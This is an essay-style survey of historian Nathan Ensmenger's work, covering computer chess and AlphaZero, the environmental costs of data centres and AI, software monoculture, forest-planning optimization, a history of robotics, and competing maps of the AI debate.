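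Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured how computing power affected the playing strength of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of about 242 points on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating. A player rated 242 points above an opponent should score about 80% against them. On this estimate, doubling the computing power adds about 73 points, and each further gain of that size requires another doubling.

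Ensmenger's explanation of why minimax was so attractive still holds after this correction, because it requires only steady progress over time, and hardware was improving exponentially too. Thompson and colleagues found that the computing power behind chess programs grew by about 38% a year, while their ratings rose by an average of 37.6 points a year. Strength therefore rose roughly linearly with time, and anyone following the tournaments would have seen steady progress.

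### Go, AlphaZero and the second act

In 2011 Ensmenger wrote that the best Go programs played only as well as an advanced amateur. A Go position can have up to 361 legal moves, which makes brute-force search hopeless. He reported that some researchers hoped Go would be a better experimental technology than chess.

Ensmenger's description of Go programs was soon out of date. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. As the researchers had hoped, the work on Go led to a method that could be used beyond Go.

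In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues describe this method, AlphaZero. A neural network estimates how promising each move in a position is and how the game will end. The program uses these estimates to decide which lines to explore. It learns by playing against itself, starting with random moves and the rules of the game. Within 24 hours of training it played chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) better than any human. In 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program of the older kind, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

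AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Silver and colleagues compare AlphaZero's selective search with the more humanlike Type B approach that Shannon had proposed. Ensmenger had argued that Type B strategies would apply more widely than minimax, and AlphaZero is good evidence for that. It also gave computer chess the second act that he said it never had, although the work began with Go. He was writing about the past and did not predict that chess would stay a dead end, but his verdict was out of date in less than six years.

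Minimax also remained in use. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, describes Stockfish as still using the alpha-beta design. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) calls Stockfish 18 the strongest chess engine. The engine searches millions of positions a second, as its predecessors did, but now scores them with a neural network. Ensmenger has been right about what he called the "extraordinary durability" of minimax.

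He wanted chess to produce ideas about thinking, so a stronger program does not fully answer him. In a 2018 editorial, Kasparov argued that AlphaZero had kept chess alive as a "laboratory of cognition". Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether people could learn something new from AlphaZero. They searched its network for patterns missing from human games and made puzzles from them. Four grandmasters tried the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same patterns. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%.

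These results are encouraging but weak. The study had no comparison group, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. The smallest gain was one more puzzle out of 16. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the training but missed its move in a related puzzle afterwards, apparently because of greater concern for material than for space.

Later work has kept to the same problem. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) points out that an engine's high score for a position is of little use to a player who cannot find the exact sequence of moves behind it. The 2026 work on motifs is an attempt to describe an engine's preferences in terms players already know, such as passed pawns and restricted pieces. There is evidence of a broader effect in Go. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which human players improved after AlphaGo by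 breaking away from traditional strategies. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) surveys research on human players, chess engines and language models, and compares the three without assuming that they reason in the same way. Researchers are again using chess as an experimental technology, though so far people have learned more from it about playing games than about how they think.

### Sutton's opposite lesson

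Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), draws the opposite conclusion from the same history in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argues that AI researchers keep trying to build human knowledge into their programs, which helps at first but then holds them back, until somebody overtakes them with a general method that can use far more computing power. Search and learning are the two methods that scale in this way. Programs won at chess in 1997 using search, and at Go twenty years later using search combined with learning. Sutton sees minimax as an early success that researchers were too disappointed to learn from, whereas Ensmenger sees it as a distraction from better ideas.

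Sutton and Ensmenger also disagree about which methods researchers were using. Sutton says that most computer chess researchers in 1997 had been working on methods based on human understanding. Ensmenger says that programmers had almost entirely given these up more than twenty years earlier. The 1991 panel supports Ensmenger, since Robert Levinson said there that brute-force search had been so successful "that little else has been tried".

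Deep Blue is not a pure example of Sutton's lesson. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen replied that it was a hybrid, because it was also a triumph of expert chess knowledge. But Feng-hsiung Hsu, who helped to build Deep Blue and its predecessor Deep Thought, told the 1991 panel that chess experts' changes to Deep Thought's evaluation function had not significantly improved its play and had sometimes made it worse.

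AlphaZero fits Sutton's argument better. It searches selectively, as Shannon wanted, but it learned to choose moves by playing itself on 5,000 specialised processors instead of being programmed with human rules. McCarthy had insisted that a Go program must divide the board into parts, but AlphaZero's designers built in no such step. This weakens Ensmenger's suggestion that minimax kept researchers from a better approach. Type B programs could not have learned this way on the computers of the 1970s, so that approach may not have been possible yet.

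The remaining disagreement is about the purpose of the research. Sutton judges a method by what machines can eventually do with it, and Ensmenger by what researchers learn from it. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration published by Tao (2026), 25 Fields medallists similarly complain that AI companies use famous problems as benchmarks, when solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding. Ensmenger does not make this comparison between mathematics and chess himself.

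## Environmental costs, robotics and the AI debate: research from 2016 to 2026

Much of Ensmenger's research since the chess article has been about the electricity, water, minerals and human labour that computers consume. He wrote about this for a general audience in "The Dirty Bits of the Computer World", a 2016 essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine about nuclear weapons and other man-made dangers. He argued that the environmental problems of computing "have not been a part of our collective conversation" about how to design and use computers.

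The project grew out of a computer ethics course he taught to informatics students, and its name is a pun. In computer science, a dirty bit shows that a program has changed a block of memory and that the computer still has to process the change. In *What are Dirty Bits?* (2015), a note on his website, Ensmenger adds a second meaning, that digital goods can be dirty because of the damage done to people and places in making them. He presented the subject to historians of technology in *The Environmental History of Computing*, a 2018 article in *Technology and Culture*, and is now writing a book on it.

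### From the mine to the cloud

Ensmenger's fullest example is Amazon, which he discusses in *The Cloud Is a Factory*, his chapter in the 2021 collection *Your Computer Is on Fire*. Amazon's retail business plainly depends on physical things. In 2017 the company shipped more than five billion packages from hundreds of warehouses to subscribers to its Prime service. Its other big business, the cloud, rents computing to customers over the internet and looks much less like heavy industry. Amazon built these systems for its own use and then began selling access to them. When Ensmenger was writing, the cloud business brought in more than $17 billion a year and most of the company's profit.

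A customer who stores photographs online sees a website and perhaps a monthly bill, while people elsewhere buy, repair and power the servers in a data centre. Ensmenger traces the materials in those servers to their sources, including lithium from South America, tin from Indonesia, cobalt from the Democratic Republic of Congo and rare earths that come almost entirely from China. Manufacturers use large amounts of clean water to turn these materials into computers, and cooling a typical data centre takes about 400,000 gallons (1.5 million litres) of fresh water a day. Recyclers in countries such as Ghana take the scrapped machines apart. Ensmenger counts these recyclers, and the lithium miners of Bolivia, as workers in the digital economy alongside the software developers of Silicon Valley.

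He calls all this a factory because he sees industrialisation as a way of combining machines, organisation and labour, which works for information as well as for cloth. He compares it to Sears, Roebuck, the American mail-order company. By 1913 Sears mailed more than 26 million catalogues a year and could fill over 40,000 orders a day. Rows of women at specialised machines processed its data, doing roughly what the cloud does for Amazon.

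The choice of word affects law and tax. Governments developed controls on industry over a long period, and Ensmenger argues that technology companies have avoided many of them by presenting themselves as something new. The word "cloud", for example, does not suggest something that needs planning permission. As an "e-commerce" firm, Amazon had a tax advantage for decades that an ordinary mail-order company would not have had. Uber treats its drivers as contractors and so avoids paying towards their Social Security.

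Some of the chapter's energy figures are inconsistent. Ensmenger writes that a typical large data centre of Amazon's kind draws 350 to 500 megawatts, and that all American data centres used 70 billion kilowatt-hours in 2016. That total averages about 8,000 megawatts, which is the draw of just 16 to 23 such centres. The country had far more data centres than that, so the ones he describes must have been exceptional. His worldwide figure of 1.4 trillion kilowatt-hours is 20 times the American one and probably includes much more than data centres. These problems make the figures unreliable for judging the size of the cloud, but they do not affect his point that it is physical.

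He also makes the bolder claim that digital technology has increased the amount of material people move and consume. This contradicts a prediction he quotes from Nicholas Negroponte of MIT, that the world would shift "from atoms to bits". His claim now has some support on energy. In *What if digitalization isn't the climate fix we imagined?*, DeWeerdt (2026) reports on 30 years of data from the G20 economies, where running digital technology has so far used more energy than it saved. Ensmenger's claim is broader, since it also covers travel, shopping and pollution.

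Supporters of data centres also use the factory comparison. Hendrix (2026), in *Pennsylvania is a Swing-State Case Study for Data Center Politics*, interviewed two researchers at the institute Data & Society about their report "The AI Factory", which draws on a year and a half of fieldwork. They found that supporters promoted data centres to Pennsylvania towns by appealing to the state's industrial past. Ensmenger had expected the comparison to make people ask harder questions, such as whether a data centre brings the jobs and tax income that a mill once did. According to Bove (2026), in *Data centers are dealing hidden damage to environmental and public health*, building a data centre rarely raises local employment permanently. Data centres are often a town's largest taxpayer, but at least ten states each lose more than $100 million a year through the tax breaks they offer to attract them.

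### Counting the damage

In September 2026 Ensmenger revisited the first essay in a new one for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. By then data centres' use of electricity and water had become a heated political issue, and when he announced the essay he asked whether this meant victory. The magazine also invited him to join the panel for its October webinar, *The Web World Wide*, on whether the internet's harms have begun to outweigh its benefits.

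Economists have also tried to estimate some of the harm in dollars. In *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, Muller (2026) used the locations and electricity use of about 2,800 American data centres in 2025 to estimate how much pollution power stations emitted to supply them. Together the data centres used roughly 250 billion kilowatt-hours, about three and a half times Ensmenger's figure for 2016. Muller calculated the cost of local air pollution with a model called AP4. Most of that cost comes from early deaths caused by breathing fine particles. For greenhouse gases, Muller used the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the economic damage from each extra tonne emitted.

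The total came to about $25 billion a year, or 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, with a range of $10 billion to $33 billion. Bove reports that $3.7 billion of this came from AI. Muller judges AI's share small compared with what AI might add to the economy. If AI raised American GDP by 1%, its share of the damage would be about 1% of the gain, and if it raised GDP by only 0.1%, about 12%. Bove gives these percentages for data centres as a whole, but they are correct only for the $3.7 billion. The full $25 billion would be about 8% of the larger gain and more than 80% of the smaller one.

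Muller was right to compare AI's damage with AI's gains, since the other data centres serve other purposes. But AI's share is unlikely to stay at 15%. He calculates that planned construction could raise electricity use and damage by up to 85% in the near term. If all of that growth were for AI, the damage from AI would rise from $3.7 billion to about $25 billion, which would look much worse against a 0.1% gain in GDP.

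The estimate also covers only the damage from generating electricity. It leaves out the mines, the manufacture of the machines, the water and the scrap, which make up most of what Ensmenger describes in the Amazon case. Some of these omissions could be large. In *The growth the AI industry wants is disastrous for climate change*, Vanderbauwhede modelled the emissions from making AI servers and constructing the buildings for them. In the worst case, these emissions were of the same order of magnitude as those from running the servers.

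The biggest omission from estimates of AI's climate damage may be what people do with it. In *At least for now, AI is making climate change worse* (Roberts, 2026), the economist Maksym Chepeliev and Holly Alpine, who left Microsoft over its work for oil companies, discuss a paper on AI tools that make it cheaper to pump oil. It estimates that these tools add up to 1.8 billion tonnes of emissions a year worldwide. That is nearly 60 times the 31 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year that a Harvard study attributed to the largest American data centres. The journalist Emily Atkin, who reported the Harvard figure in November 2026, thinks it is a large undercount because companies disclose so little. Even so, anyone counting only electricity could miss most of the climate damage if the oil estimate is anywhere near right.

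There are good arguments that public worry has gone too far in other respects. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), one critic of the popular figures estimates that 200 to 1,000 chatbot prompts would raise an average person's emissions and water use by 1%. McKibben (2026), in *Hold my (warm) beer*, quotes Aniket Shah, a sustainability strategist at the bank Jefferies, as saying that growing demand from data centres is not among the top five causes of climate change. The world emits about 50 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, so even several times the Harvard figure would be a small part of the total.

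Ensmenger ends the Amazon chapter by asking what the factory is for, "and for whom". His argument does not depend on data centres being a leading cause of climate change, and a national total doesn't show who benefits or who is harmed. Texas and Virginia bear about 30% of the damages Muller estimates. The people breathing the particles there, and the later generations who will live with the warming, are mostly not the people who will profit from AI.

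### Monoculture, from cotton fields to AI

Ensmenger and members of his research group at Indiana have examined another borrowed word, "monoculture", the farming term for growing a single crop. Their paper, "Beyond Microsoft and Monsanto", appeared in April 2026 at CHI, the main conference on how people interact with computers. According to the abstract, which Ensmenger posted on his website, computer security researchers began to talk about "software monocultures" in the late 1980s, and within a decade people could use the comparison as though it needed no defence.

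Security writers used examples from farming to illustrate the risks of monoculture. Dash (2006), in *Monoculture Considered Harmful*, cites a 2002 article by John Quarterman, who compared the internet to the cotton-growing economy that the boll weevil, a small beetle, devastated in the early 20th century. Later writers often used the Gros Michel banana, which growers planted so widely that a single disease ended its commercial use. In 2003, Dan Geer and other security experts applied the idea to Microsoft Windows in a much-discussed report, and Geer lost his job over it, as Dash (2006) recalls in *Revisiting the Software Monoculture*.

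Suppose, to illustrate the technical argument, that an operating system has a 10% chance each year of containing a flaw that lets a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) infect every computer running it. If all computers run the same system, there is a 10% chance of losing all of them. If they are divided equally among four systems with unrelated flaws, that chance falls to 1 in 10,000. But the chance of losing at least a quarter of them rises to 34%, and the average number of infected computers stays the same, so diversity mainly protects against total loss.

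Even this much depends on how flawed the software is. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) points out that the web server Apache was more common than Microsoft's equivalent but had not suffered similar worms, and blames the difference on Microsoft's poor workmanship. *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (2013) reports that claims about software diversity still rested mostly on common sense and intuition because nobody had a proper way to measure it. This fits the CHI authors' complaint that people in computing took the comparison for granted.

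Their main objection is that it makes a question of power look like a fact of nature. If one company sold all four operating systems in the example above, the computers would be safer from worms, but their owners would depend on that company as much as before. In agricultural history, they find that dependency, monopoly and lock-in, when leaving a system costs too much, hold monocultures in place. Farmers who plant one crop may depend on one company for seed and chemicals, which is presumably why Monsanto, a maker of both, is in the title.

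The authors are less convincing if they mean that everybody in computing overlooked monopoly. Geer and his co-authors evidently saw the connection, since they titled their report "CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly". The word that caught on, however, was the farming term "monoculture".

The CHI authors think a new monoculture is now forming around AI systems and the energy-hungry infrastructure behind them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) examines what happens when many organisations make decisions with the same algorithm, for example in hiring. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that this is less of a problem than critics suppose. They show that using several algorithms brings in more information, but only for cases where the single shared algorithm is no better than any of the alternatives. Both papers could be right, because a hospital or a town might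 get excellent decisions from a shared AI system and still have no power to refuse a higher price for it.

### Forests and robots

Monoculture is also part of the history of forestry. *Culture in the Code* (2026), a paper on anthropology and AI, retells James Scott's account in *Seeing Like a State* of the German foresters who began planting timber trees in regular rows in the 18th century. The rows were easy to measure, and production and tax income rose. Foresters around the world copied the method, but eventually the forests began to die.

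Ensmenger announced a talk called "How a computer sees a forest" for the American Society for Environmental History's conference in March 2026. The title seems to echo Scott's. The talk was about FORPLAN, which the US Forest Service used to plan its national forests. FORPLAN relied on linear programming, a standard method in operations research, which Ensmenger had studied at Princeton. The planner describes the forest as a list of quantities, sets limits on them and gives each a value, and the computer finds the combination with the highest total value.

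In an invented example, a forest covers 1,000 hectares. Each hectare is worth $300 if loggers cut it and $100 to visitors if it is left standing, and the law protects at least 400 hectares. The best plan is to cut 600 hectares and leave 400, for a total of $220,000. If the planner decides that a standing hectare is worth $350, the best plan is to cut nothing. Both calculations are correct, but the answer depends on a value that somebody had to choose, and anything without a value or a limit has no effect on the plan. Ensmenger put "optimization" in quotation marks in the talk's subtitle, so he probably doubts that such a plan is best in any neutral sense.

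His robotics project is closer to his earlier work on programmers. With two Indiana colleagues, Selma Šabanović and Staša Milojević, he is writing *Building the Dream Robot: People, Institutions, and the Making of Robotics*, a history of robotics as a discipline rather than of robots. They signed a publishing contract with Springer Nature in August 2026 and expect the book in late 2027. Programmers never agreed on what their profession was, and roboticists faced a comparable problem because they came from mechanical engineering, computer science and several other fields.

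As part of the groundwork, Ensmenger went to Rotterdam in September 2024 to help record oral histories with leading roboticists, as he notes on his website (Ensmenger, 2026). The interviews took place at a conference marking 40 years of the field's main international meeting, and belong to a larger robotics history project run by the engineering association IEEE. They can preserve details that never appeared in published papers, such as why a laboratory dropped a project. They also favour people who succeeded and stayed in the field, which is an awkward bias for a historian who usually studies the people a profession left out.

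### Maps of the AI debate

In October 2026 Ensmenger and his doctoral student Ashlee Mirizio announced a paper, "Mapping the AI Debate: Beyond Binary Tribes and Flattened Landscapes", for the MOSAICS Symposium, a meeting of humanities, social science and arts scholars who study AI. They think the debate about AI is messier and more interesting than the two-sided contest many people see, whether between "boomers" and "doomers" or between ethics people and safety people. They examine three popular ways of dividing up the debate and compare each to a map, which is useful for some purposes and badly distorting for others.

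One of these maps is the label TESCREAL, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined for a group of futurist movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The label helps trace the ideas and people these movements share. It is a bad guide to what their members want done about AI, because it groups people who hope to build superhuman machines as soon as possible with people who want to stop anyone from building them.

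Another map of the debate separates AI ethics, whose researchers mostly study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, from AI safety, whose researchers worry more about future systems that people cannot control. This split became widely visible in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. According to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), more than 30,000 people signed the letter, but many who worked on AI policy strongly criticised it. Some of them thought it drew attention away from present dangers and towards speculative ones. A third map, based on talk of apocalypse, sorts people by whether they expect AI to end in catastrophe.

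Others had already argued against dividing the AI debate into two teams. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (2023), Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas describe the stereotype of each side, each side's complaints about the other, and where the two really differ and agree. They accept that the tension is real, but they worry that people who believe in two hostile camps will start to behave like members of one, and they give practical suggestions for avoiding this.

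Ensmenger and Mirizio add a study of the people who draw the maps. They argue that the distortions "tell you a lot about the people doing the mapmaking". Historians of science often ask who gained from a way of classifying things, and it is easy to find cases that suit this approach. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* introduces new AI journalists to the rival camps. Justen discloses that his employer gets money from Coefficient Giving, a foundation he calls a major player in the debate. A map with few sides is also clearly useful to a centre that wants to host a dialogue. The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard divides the debate into accelerationists, "safetyists" and skeptics, and held a discussion with one speaker for each.

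Justen's guide could still be fair despite the funding, and a prediction of catastrophe could be correct even if the person making it benefits from the attention, so judging how dangerous AI is requires other evidence. Ensmenger does not appear to have published a detailed view on that question, or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. His public comments on AI have been more about work and resources. In 2023 he gave a talk on Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano*, a 1952 novel about a society in which machines have taken most people's jobs, and called the book highly relevant to the present.
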